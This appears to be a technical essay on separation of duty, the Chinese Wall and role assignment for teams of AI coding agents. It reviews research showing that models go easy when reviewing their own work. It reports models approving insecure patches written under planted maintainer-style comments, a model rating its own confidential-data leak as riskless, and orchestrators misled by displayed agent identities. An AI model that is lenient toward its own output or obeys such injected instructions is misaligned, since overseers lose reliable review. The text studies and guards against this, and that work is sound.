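The rule is too strict for the software team, because the matrix lets one agent both test and review a change. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) proposes a looser rule called history-based separation. Under this rule, a party may hold roles that cover a whole task and may act on the same object more than once, but may not perform every action in the task on that object.

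Taken literally, their rule would be too loose here, because an agent could write, test, review and deploy a change as long as another agent audited it. The team can fix this by treating each marked pair in the matrix as a separate task, so that an agent that has done one duty in the pair cannot do the other on the same change. To apply the rule, the system needs a record of which party did what to which object, which Simon and Zurko describe as a three-dimensional table of principals, actions and targets. They also note that some steps must follow a particular order. For the software team, approval should come after the last edit.

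### Applying the rules to a pool of agents

Suppose the team has four instances, A to D, and any of them can take any role. History-based rules would allow the following assignments for the tax-rounding and invoice-layout changes.

| | Write | Test | Review | Deploy | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rounding | A | B | B | C | D |
| Invoice layout | B | A | A | C | D |

Static rules would forbid agents A and B from each writing one change and reviewing the other's. The history-based rules apply to each change separately, so they do not prevent A and B from going easy on each other. If that is a concern, the team can add a rule that two agents may not review each other's work within the same week.

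Suppose B corrects a line while reviewing the tax change, then approves the result. B is now a co-author, so its approval is partly self-review. The system should treat the correction as a new act of writing, cancel the earlier test and approval, and find another reviewer.

Nash and Poland's label needs a small adjustment to handle this. It has only one space for each type of step, so recording B as the writer would erase A's name. A could then approve a version that is still mostly its own work. The label should instead list everyone who has edited the change, and the system should refuse approval from anyone on the list. The system should also tie each approval to the exact version the reviewer read.

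A reviewer can contribute to a change without editing it. If B suggests a corrected line in a comment and A pastes it in, the label lists only A as the author, but B would be approving its own code. A strict rule would make B a co-author whenever its wording ends up in the change, but then every useful suggestion would disqualify the reviewer who made it. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers describe problems freely, but to require a second reviewer if they supply the code for the fix.

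Sandhu, like Nash and Poland, also allows for staff shortages. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and nobody else is available to approve it, a clerk can take over responsibility for the preparation so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. Nash and Poland have the clerk repeat the step, whereas Sandhu would also let the system replace the supervisor's name with the clerk's. A human clerk is then answerable for the voucher. But an agent can start a new instance within seconds and have it recorded as the writer, and if the code stays the same, the original writer will still be approving its own work. A software team should therefore not allow this kind of name swap. If no independent reviewer is available, a new writer should start again from the ticket.

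The record also has to identify the right party. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the principals that belong to one user, so that a person with two accounts cannot use one to approve what they did with the other. For agents, the group should include every instance the writer started and any other that takes instructions from it.

Sandhu extends the principle to the people who build automated systems. He wrote that preparation, approval and issue should stay separate steps even when a program makes the approval decision, although some argued in 1990 that automating approval made the separation pointless. He also wrote that no single programmer should be able to modify all three steps. For agents, this would mean that anyone who can edit the writer's instructions should not also be able to edit the reviewer's.

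### Agents that serve competing clients

The rules so far concern what an agent has done. The Chinese Wall concerns what it has read. Suppose the team starts maintaining invoicing programs for outside clients: two rival supermarket chains, Norton and Sutton, and a hospital. An agent that has seen Norton's discounts should not go on to work for Sutton. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, set out a rule that the orchestrating program could apply as follows:

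1. Put every file in a dataset for the client it concerns, and group the datasets of competing clients into a conflict class. Norton and Sutton share a class, and the hospital has its own.
2. Keep a table with a row for each agent and a column for each file. It starts empty.
3. When an agent asks to read a file, compare that file with every file the agent has already read. Allow the request only if each earlier file belongs either to the same client or to a different conflict class.
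4. Record the new file in the table.
5. Before an agent writes to a client's files, check that it cannot read confidential files belonging to any other client.

A new agent can start with any client. Once it opens either Norton's or Sutton's files, the program will block it from opening the other's.

Step 5 prevents information from leaking through a third client. Suppose one agent works for Norton and the hospital, and another for Sutton and the hospital. If the first copied Norton's discounts into a hospital file, the second could read them there. The rule severely restricts agents that write code. An agent that has opened both Norton's and the hospital's files can write to neither, so in practice each agent that writes can serve only one client.

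Under this rule, the team also needs at least as many agents as there are clients in the largest conflict class, as Brewer and Nash prove. It may need more if agents choose their clients freely, since every agent might open Norton's files first and leave nobody able to work for Sutton. Assigning clients in advance avoids this.

Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised information, which is data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Any agent may read it, which allows general comparisons between clients. They assume that data can be disguised this way, and note that there must be enough of it to stop people from working out the source. In code, a product name left in a comment could reveal the client.

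Their model puts each company in exactly one conflict class, which is awkward if Norton also runs a bank and so competes with two groups of clients. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter on the policy, reports that in 1989 Lin identified a major flaw in the original proof. The chapter instead describes conflicts as a relation between pairs of companies. A team could do the same by listing the pairs of clients that compete and checking each request against the list.

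### What an agent has seen

Brewer and Nash insist that each row of the table stand for a human user, not for a user running a particular program. Otherwise a user could read Norton's files through one program and Sutton's through another. Agents raise the same problem if every new instance gets an empty row, because an orchestrating program can then send one instance to read Norton's files and another to read Sutton's, and combine their reports. The orchestrating program therefore needs its own row, which includes everything its instances report to it. To serve both clients, the team would need a separate orchestrating program for each, or one that assigns tasks without reading the results.

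Unlike a human analyst, who cannot choose to forget a client's plans, an agent can lose some of what it has seen when the orchestrating program replaces it with a fresh instance. How much it loses depends on where the information is stored.

| Where the information is | What happens in a fresh instance |
|---|---|
| Context | It disappears, unless someone copies it or a summary of it into the new instance's prompt |
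| Stored memory, such as notes or a searchable database | It remains available if the new instance can read the same memory |
| A model fine-tuned (trained further) on the client's data | It may remain in every instance that runs on that model |

An agent has therefore "seen" more than the files it opened itself. The table should give a row to each memory store and each fine-tuned model as well. A new instance then starts with everything recorded for its model, its memory and its prompt:

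seen(instance) = seen(model) ∪ seen(memory) ∪ seen(prompt)

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined. Each file the instance reads adds to the instance's row, and each note it saves adds that whole row to the memory store's row.

Suppose the team fine-tunes a model on Norton's code. Every instance of that model starts with Norton in its row, so none can work for Sutton, even with an empty context. If the team fine-tunes the model on both clients' code, no instance can work for either without breaking the rule. Deleting the training files does not help, because the model may still reproduce what it learned from them. Keeping client data in separate memory stores is safer, since the team can disconnect or delete a store without retraining the model.

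This treatment is cautious, because an instance may never use most of what its model or memory contains. But it is hard to prove that information available to an instance did not influence it, and the Chinese Wall is meant to make such proof unnecessary.

For confidentiality, a fresh instance counts as a new party if it has an empty context, no access to the old memory and a model that was not trained on the client's data. For review, a fresh instance of the model that wrote the change has no earlier reasoning to defend, but it may still misread the ticket in the same way. The team should record which model and which instance wrote each change, and keep that record after the instance has gone. It can then require a different model for review if fresh instances prove not independent enough.

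## Assigning agents to roles under the rules

The separation rules exclude some assignments but do not determine one. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign five duties to four agents, and only 48 satisfy the software team's conflict matrix. Assigning the duties one at a time can also leave a duty that no agent is allowed to take. Suppose only agent 1 has permission to review. If it writes the change for the tax-rounding ticket, no agent can review its work, but the team could have completed the ticket if agent 2 had written the change.

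### The workflow satisfiability problem

Computer scientists call the search for an assignment that breaks no rule the *workflow satisfiability problem*. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) states it using four inputs:

- U, the set of users (here, the agents)
- S, the set of steps (here, the duties)
- A, a list of which users have permission to perform which steps
- C, the constraints

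A plan π assigns each step to one user. It is valid if every user has permission for their assigned steps and the plan satisfies every constraint. Each X in the conflict matrix becomes a separation constraint (s, s′, ≠), which requires π(s) ≠ π(s′). A "binding of duty" constraint (s, s′, =) requires the same user for both steps. A team might use one to have the agent that wrote a change also make the corrections a reviewer asks for.

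*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) traces the literature back to Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri in 1997, who wrote the constraints as a logic program and gave an algorithm for assigning people to steps that follow one another in a fixed sequence. Crampton extended this to workflows in which some steps can run in parallel. If no valid assignment exists, an administrator has to either grant somebody extra permissions, which breaks the original policy, or cancel the work. Solving the problem in advance is meant to avoid that choice.

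Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed plan is quick to check but a valid one can be hard to find. There are nᵏ ways to assign k steps to n users, as *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) points out, so trying every plan is impractical with a large pool. With a thousand agents and five steps, there are 10¹⁵ possible plans.

Wang and Li also noticed that k is usually small and n is usually what grows. When all the constraints are of the "different agent" kind, a small k limits the search. Any duty that at least k agents have permission for can be left until last, because the other k − 1 duties occupy at most k − 1 agents and so leave one free. Each remaining duty has at most k − 1 candidates, so there are at most (k − 1)ᵏ plans to try, however large the pool. For five duties that is 1,024. A "same agent" constraint adds no difficulty, because the two duties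 can be merged into one that only agents with both permissions may perform.

Problems like this, whose difficulty depends on one small number, are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2012) proves that, in an important special case, a program can quickly reduce the pool of users until it has no more users than there are steps.

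The same argument shows that a team with enough interchangeable agents always has a valid plan. If every duty has at least five candidates, all five duties can be set aside and filled in any order. The search matters only when a permission is scarce, for example when just two agents hold the deployment key.

Having few steps makes the problem easier only for some kinds of rule. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) notes that the general problem is "W[1]-hard", which means that there is very probably no algorithm that solves it quickly whenever the number of steps is small. An arbitrary list of named agents who must not work together can make the problem this hard. But Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, prove that the problem stays tractable if each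 rule depends only on which group a user belongs to, such as a department. An example is a rule that the reviewer must run on a different underlying model from the writer.

### How many agents the work needs

If any agent can do any duty, finding the minimum number of agents is a graph-colouring problem. Each duty is a dot, and a line joins every two duties that conflict. Each colour stands for one agent, so dots joined by a line must have different colours. The minimum number of agents is the smallest number of colours that meets this rule.

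In the software team, writing, review, deployment and auditing all conflict with one another, so they need four colours. Testing conflicts with writing and auditing, but it can share a colour with review or deployment. The minimum number of agents for the five duties is therefore four. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give the four conflicting duties to four agents, and each leaves two choices of tester, which gives the 48 valid plans.

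The size of the largest group of duties that all conflict with one another gives the right number of agents here, but it can be too low. Suppose five duties form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. No three of them all conflict with one another, so this method gives two agents. But if two agents take alternate duties around the ring, the fifth duty conflicts with one duty of each agent, so the team needs a third.

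Colouring is a hard problem for large graphs, and Wang and Li used it to prove that "different agent" rules alone make workflow satisfiability hard. A stricter matrix can also require more agents. If the team decided that testing conflicts with both review and deployment, all five duties would conflict with one another, and four agents could no longer do the work.

### If an agent drops out

A plan that uses every agent has no spare agents. *Resilience* means that the work can still finish when up to t agents are missing. Wang and Li defined three levels of resilience. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes these levels as a game in which one player removes agents and the other tries to complete the work.

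| Resilience | When agents can drop out | Whether they can return |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Before the work starts | No |
| Decremental | Before or during the work | No |
| Dynamic | Before or during the work | Yes |

The software team with four agents has none of these kinds of resilience, even for t = 1. Adding a fifth agent that can do every duty gives it static and decremental resilience to the loss of one agent. Dynamic resilience requires a sixth, because a temporary absence can cause more problems than a permanent one. Suppose agent 1 writes the code, agent 2 tests it, and agent 2 then becomes unavailable, so agents 3 and 4 do the review and deployment. Agent 5 should then audit. If agent 5 becomes unavailable just as agent 2 returns, only one agent is missing, but no one can audit because the other four have all done duties that conflict with auditing.

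Checking decremental or dynamic resilience is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be even harder than NP-complete, because the program has to consider every sequence of moves and replies. For a small team, the program can enumerate them. Extra agents help only if they have the right permissions. Every duty needs more than t agents with permission to do it, and this necessary condition is easy to check.

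Leaving the choice of agent open for as long as possible also helps. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) notes that if a plan has already assigned a step to someone who is absent, the work must wait for that person. Without an advance assignment, the work stops only if everyone with permission for the next step is away.

These definitions count individual absences, which suits human teams. Replacing one failed agent instance takes seconds, but an outage at a model's provider removes every instance of that model at once. If a team has only two models and its rules require different models for writing and review, its work stops when either model fails. The team should therefore count t in models or providers as well as in instances.

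### Finding the best assignment

Usually several plans are valid and some are better than others. Suppose the team has scored its four agents on each duty from 0 to 1, perhaps based on their past work.

| | Write | Test | Review | Deploy | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
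| Agent 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Without rules, the team takes the highest score in each column, for a total of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 4.4. Agent 1 then writes the change, tests it and reviews its own work.

With the rules, the colouring leaves only two cases, since the tester must also be either the deployer or the reviewer.

1. **The deployer tests.** Add the two scores together, which gives 1.7 for agents 1 and 2 and 1.3 for agents 3 and 4. The best scores for writing, review, deployment with testing, and auditing are now 0.9, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.8, or 4.3 in all. But only agent 1 scores 0.9 at writing or at review, and it can't do both. The cheapest concession is to give review to agent 3 at 0.8, so no plan in this case can beat 4.2.
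2. **The reviewer tests.** The combined scores are 1.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2, and the column maxima total 4.4. They again need agent 1 in two places. Moving it off review costs 0.3. Moving it off writing costs 0.3 if agent 3 writes, and more if agent 2 does, because agent 2 is also the best deployer. The best total is 4.1.
3. **Compare the two.** The first case reaches its limit of 4.2 when agent 1 writes, agent 2 tests and deploys, agent 3 reviews and agent 4 audits.

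Separation causes a loss of 0.2, or about 4.5% of the unrestricted total. Half of the loss comes from testing and half from review, where the team must use its second-best agent.

Separation probably lowers the total by less than 0.2. The unrestricted plan's total of 4.4 depends on agent 1 reviewing its own code as well as it reviews anyone else's. If its scores for testing and review each fell by 0.1 when the work was its own, the unrestricted plan would also total 4.2, and separation would not lower the total at all. To measure the loss accurately, a team should score agents on their own work as well as on work by others.

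The orchestrating program could also start a second instance of agent 1. One copy would write and the other would test and review, which would return the total to 4.4 without breaking a rule. The scores cannot show whether two agents running on the same model should count as two.

### Conflicts between agents

Haibin Zhu, a computer scientist at Nipissing University in Canada, has developed this kind of calculation under the name *group role assignment*. The basic version uses a matrix Q of qualifications, like the table above, and a vector L that gives the number of agents each role needs. Each agent takes at most one role, and the aim is to maximize total qualification. *Group role assignment via a Kuhn-Munkres algorithm-based solution* (Zhu, Zhou and Alkins, 2012) solves this problem efficiently with the Kuhn-Munkres algorithm, also known as the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that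 finds the best one-to-one matching without trying every possible matching.

Zhu then added conflicts between agents in *Role Assignment for an Agent Group in Consideration of Conflicts among Agents* (2012) and later work. Unlike separation of duty, which stops one agent from holding two conflicting roles, this rule stops two conflicting agents from sharing a role. A software team might need it if two reviewers have to approve each change and agents 2 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes. One exact method bars one agent in each conflicting pair from each role that needs more than one agent, then solves the ordinary assignment problem that remains. It repeats this for every combination of choices about which agent to bar, so t pairs and s such roles require 2^(s×t) runs. With four pairs and four roles, that is 65,536 runs.

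Zhu (2020), in *Group Multi-Role Assignment With Conflicting Roles and Agents*, combines both types of conflict and lets an agent hold several roles. The role conflicts fit into one line of algebra, which Noroozi Rasoolabadi, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Solving the Many to Many Grouped Task Allocation Problem via E-CARGO*, write in roughly this form:

Y[i, j₁] + Y[i, j₂] ≤ 1 whenever roles j₁ and j₂ conflict

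In the model, Y[i, j] is 1 if agent i has role j and 0 otherwise, and no agent can have two conflicting roles. In the example, a telecommunications company in Tehran assigns 18 officers to oversee the projects of 11 managers. Each officer may handle only one type of project and has a limited number of hours per day. The model also subtracts a fixed penalty for every pairing of an officer with a manager, to avoid spreading the work across too many people. Off-the-shelf optimisation software can solve the model.

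The officers' total hours must at least equal the hours the work requires, but that is not sufficient. The conflicts would still rule out three very fast agents in the software team, even though they might have enough time for all five duties.

Letting agent 3 review some agents' code but not agent 1's requires a third type of conflict, which forbids a pair of assignments, such as "agent 1 writes" together with "agent 3 reviews". *On Solving the Assignment Problem with Conflicts* (Montemanni and Smith, 2026) studies these conflicts in one-to-one matching. They make the problem much harder in general, but a free solver from Google found the best answer to all 130 test problems, which had between 5,000 and 200,000 conflicting pairs, though a few groups of problems took very long.

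Such a rule can considerably lower the best score a small team can reach. Suppose agents 1 and 3 share a model, and the team forbids either from reviewing the other's code. That removes both the best plan and the runner-up, in which agent 3 writes and agent 1 tests and reviews. The best remaining plan scores 4.0, with agent 2 writing, agent 1 testing and deploying, agent 3 reviewing and agent 4 auditing. The loss from separation has doubled to 0.4.

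### Declaring which roles are compatible

Researchers on multi-agent systems write the rules differently, as part of a description of the whole organisation. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) introduced one model for doing this, MOISE+, in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations in Multiagent Systems*. The designer lists the roles, the number of agents each needs and the roles that one agent may combine. Any two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise. In the paper's example of a football team, the leader may also play as a back.

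This default is safer than a conflict matrix. If the software team adds a role for changing the reviewer's checklist and forgets to consider its conflicts, a blank cell in the matrix would let the writer hold that role too. In MOISE+, no agent could hold it alongside another role until somebody declared the two compatible.

But compatibility in MOISE+ is also transitive, so if role A is compatible with B, and B with C, then A is compatible with C. This can conflict with separation of duty. Suppose the software team declares testing compatible with review and with deployment, in both directions. Review is then compatible with deployment through testing, so the model allows a reviewer to deploy, which the matrix forbids. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) keeps the transitive rule in the formal definition of the later software. The team can avoid the problem with one-way declarations that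 let a reviewer or a deployer take on testing but do not let a tester take on review or deployment.

These declarations apply within a group, such as the football team's defence. If the software team creates a new group for each change, an agent can write in one group and review in another, much as history-based rules allow. However, the check covers only the roles an agent currently holds, so, like static rules, it fails to catch an agent that switches from Writer to Reviewer partway through a change.

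Moise, the software built on the model, includes a platform that enforces the specification. By default, the platform blocks an agent from adopting an incompatible role, but the designer can instead have it oblige another agent to deal with the violation. The platform doesn't search for the best assignment, because agents choose their own roles.

### A solver or an orchestrating model

In many recent systems of language-model agents, an orchestrating model assigns work as it goes, without a solver or declared compatibilities. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes one such system, which turns mathematics into computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator sets each sub-agent's role, instructions, files and model grade when it dispatches a task.

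A solver needs someone to list the duties and supply the scores, whereas a language model can read a ticket and work out that it also calls for an unplanned database change. The model can also react to events. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) describes systems that replace failed agents, reschedule tasks and reorganise the team during the work.

The team loses the guarantee that the plan obeys the rules. *DART* (2026) gives each subtask to the agent with the highest score for reputation, success rate, reliability and skill. That score has no term for conflicts of duty, so on the table above it would behave like the unrestricted plan and could easily assign agent 1 to review its own work. *AdaptOrch* (2026) assigns parallel subtasks to model instances in rotation, which isn't safe either. If four agents took the five software duties this way, agent 1 would write the change and, on its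 second turn, audit it.

An orchestrating model can also be misled. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how the identities displayed for agents can change an orchestrator's decisions about which agents do the work and which verify it. An attacker who can make an agent look reputable might get it chosen as reviewer without changing any code. A solver isn't directly influenced by displayed identities, but it assigns roles using whatever scores it receives.

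Average scores are also a poor measure of whether a model obeys the rules. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests whether networks of language-model agents can solve coordination problems by exchanging messages. In one task, a form of colouring, neighbouring agents must choose different groups, and the score is the share of neighbouring pairs that do. By the same measure, a plan that broke one of the software team's eight conflict rules would score 87.5%, even if that rule was the one against reviewing one's own code.

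A system can combine the two approaches by fixing some choices in advance. In *Kaer* (2026), a language model plans the subtasks and gives each to one agent, but it works from a central registry of what each agent can do and which other agents may receive its output. Agents cannot start other agents, so a writer could not create its own reviewer. *Relic* (2026) lets team members divide up the tasks as they work but fixes which roles must approve a release.

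For the software team, the orchestrating model could list the duties and suggest scores, and an ordinary program could then choose the assignment. The program should run again before each duty starts, keeping the assignments for finished duties fixed and removing any missing agents. For this kind of use, Crampton and colleagues call for algorithms fast enough to run inside a workflow system as well as at the design stage. Dos Santos and Ranise note that solving the whole problem again at every request is inefficient in a large organisation, but with five duties and four agents the program would check at most 1,024 plans.

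The program checks the whole plan because checking only the next step would let agent 1 write the change even when it is the only possible reviewer. No valid plan begins that way, so the program would assign the writing to another agent. A misled model could still get a weak agent assigned to review by inflating that agent's score, but it could not have the writer review its own change.

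## What happens when a model reviews its own work

Barring the writer of a change from reviewing it can exclude the team's best reviewer. Organisations accept this with people because authors tend to defend their earlier decisions, favour their own way of doing things, and misread a task the same way twice. All three problems could apply to a language model. A new session, meaning a fresh instance of the same model that receives the change but not the conversation that produced it, would not remedy all of them.

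| Effect | How it appears in a model | Does a new session remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | It rates a change more highly because the change is part of its own earlier output | Largely |
| Style preference | It favours text like the text it produces itself | No |
| Missing knowledge | It fails to detect the error, whoever made it | No |

An agent's commitment to what it has already written is only part of the problem. If it were the whole problem, a second instance of the best agent could review the first one's work, and the team would lose nothing.

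### Rating the same patch as its own or as a user's

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model rates an action differently depending on whose turn contains it. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and three formats:

- **New context:** the user's message contains the action and asks for a rating.
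- **Later turn:** the model's own earlier turn contains the action, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in one response.

In one coding task, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real bug reports and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, with instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the model how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing emails and confidential documents.

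The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

Suppose two correct patches get ratings of 6 and 9, and two incorrect ones get 2 and 5. Each correct patch has a higher rating than each incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to all four ratings would not change that. But if only the incorrect patches gain two points, their ratings become 4 and 7. The 7 is higher than the correct patch's 6, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

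When the model rated patches in a new context, its ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means that out of 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch, the model would misrank about 1 in a new context, 8 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 11 in the same turn. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so the bias was greatest for the patches a review most needs to catch. These figures appear to come from patches by one model, GPT-5, but all ten models showed the bias in at least some tasks.

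In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was its own earlier output. In another, involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context but 0 after committing the leak itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason made no consistent difference.

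Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. A rule that hides authors' names would therefore do little to reduce this bias, while reviewing the patch outside the conversation in which it was written should reduce it a great deal. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a post on the work, reports that models in a new context showed very little leniency towards their own patches. But the tests used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in an agent's day-long session is still unknown.

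### Why tests on fixed examples hide the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer on saved patches that they already know to be good or bad. They can imitate self-review by pasting a saved patch into the model's earlier turn, but the bias mostly disappears if another model wrote the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the later-turn and the same-turn formats. A developer who relied on that test would expect the model to rate a bad patch above a good one in about 1 of every 100 pairs, but it might do so in 8 or 11 when reviewing its own work.

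The developer would probably also set the approval threshold too low. Suppose faulty patches in the saved set rarely score above 5, so the developer approves anything that scores 6 or more. If the model adds two points to the scores of its own faulty patches, many of them will pass.

Fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias. In the fixed phishing scenarios, ratings shifted when the scenario presented the action as the model's own. For code, though, a reliable test has to let the model write the patches it will rate, then run the software's tests to see which ones work.

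In the same comparison, the later-turn format raised ratings mostly for the model's own patches, so a general tendency to give higher ratings in that format cannot fully explain the bias. Something about the patch itself must also matter, perhaps its resemblance to what the model would write. The researchers did not identify the mechanism.

### Commitment to an earlier answer

Other experiments support the idea that a model sticks to an answer more firmly when its context presents that answer as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when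 they hid it.

Some of the extra switching was chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. More switching is also not always better. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as the rules of probability warranted. A writer may therefore abandon a correct solution when a reviewer objects, even if it defends a faulty one when no reviewer objects.

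*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured corrections instead of confidence. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and defined the "blind spot" as

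1 − (share corrected in the model's response ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of identical ones in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often correct the error but did not start doing so on their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui measured whether a model recovered partway through a problem, not how it rated finished work, so this result need not contradict the finding that extra reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias.

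Results were much weaker for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They might have caught more if explicitly asked for a review. Still, the contrast suggests that the planted errors were unusually easy to see, and that moving a model's real errors into a new context may leave most of them undetected.

### Errors that a new context does not reveal

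The clearest evidence of such errors comes from a study of code modernisation, which means moving old programs to newer languages. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty contained a trap. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so the same code can produce different results without an error message.

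The models changed the behaviour of the trap functions in 262 of 660 attempts. A separate call then showed the same model the old and new code and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The model wrongly answered yes in 83 of the 262 cases (31.7%). The model was not continuing its earlier conversation, and nobody had told it that the code was its own, so self-attribution bias is an unlikely explanation.

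The average hides a large split between models:

| Share of its own behaviour changes that the model endorsed | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 21% to 26% | 2 |
| 77% to 100% | 3 |

Based on each model's rate, the bottom three models account for 70 of the 83 endorsements. The model that endorsed all of its changes made fewer of them than several others, so skill at writing the code did not predict skill at reviewing it. In one review, that model correctly described how division differs between the two versions of Python, then concluded that the result would be the same. "Missing knowledge" is therefore not quite accurate as a name for the problem, since a model can have the relevant fact and fail to apply it.

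Reddy and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which weakens the comparison between models. A model that answered "no" to every question would endorse none of its errors but would be useless as a reviewer. They also did not have other models review the same code, so the study cannot show that models review their own code worse than other models would. It does show that a separate call to the same model is not a dependable check. On a few of the division problems, at least eight of the 11 models failed however the researchers worded the request.

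### A fresh session against the same session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews with and without the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every item under four conditions.

| What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
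|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The original conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| A new session with the request and the item | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| A new session with the item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Precision is the share of reported defects that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

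Removing the conversation raised F1 from 27.1% to 28.6%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26); chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time. The fresh reviewer found slightly fewer of the planted errors but scored slightly higher because it reported fewer defects that matched none of them. The only clear result was that a second review in the original conversation did worse than a review in a new session.

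Song discloses several problems with the records. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage for new sessions based on only the first of three runs. In the second run, the reviewer in the original conversation scored higher. Song also excluded one whole run of same-session reviews because 92% of its defect descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made the difference significant. The remaining records contain no raw model output, so Song describes them as unverified. Many of the new-session reviews were in English, but the scoring program compared them with Korean descriptions and may have missed some matches as a result.

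### Why the ratings moved more than the defects found

A large shift in ratings is compatible with a small change in defects found, partly because the two experiments measured different things. A reviewer can lower a rating from 8 to 5 without identifying any particular fault, which is enough to block a patch if the threshold is 6, but it has to locate a defect to report one. Reviewing in a new session could therefore make a model much better at deciding which patches to block without making it much better at finding defects.

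The errors also came from different sources. Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches that the models had just written, so any mistakes were their own. In a later audit, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song explains that the errors in the 30 items came from separate sessions. The experiment's script then pasted the altered item into a new user message, even for the same-session reviewer, though Song has no record of the prompts that the sessions actually received. If they followed the script, the same-session reviewer was checking user-supplied text for errors it had not made. Self-attribution bias tends to be weak under those conditions.

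A new session also helps only with errors that the model can recognise. If a model makes 100 errors and could recognise 10 of them in somebody else's code, a new session can recover at most those 10, however much it lowers the ratings. Song's audit fits this explanation, because removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors the model could find. Of the planted errors found in reviews with or without the conversation, 59.9% were found in both, about the same overlap as between repeated reviews under a single condition (52.2% and 61.8%).

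The AUROC of 0.99 implies that a fresh reviewer can identify almost every faulty patch, but the modernisation study makes it unwise to expect that elsewhere. Song's experiment had noisy scores and only 30 items, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. On balance, a new session is worth using because it takes little effort and removes a known bias, but the evidence is too weak to count on it finding many more defects.

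### Preference for its own style

Research on models as judges began by testing whether a model prefers its own text to another author's. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested three models on news summaries. All three showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a human's summary, and GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own work. Later researchers suggested that models favour text they find predictable, which includes their own output.

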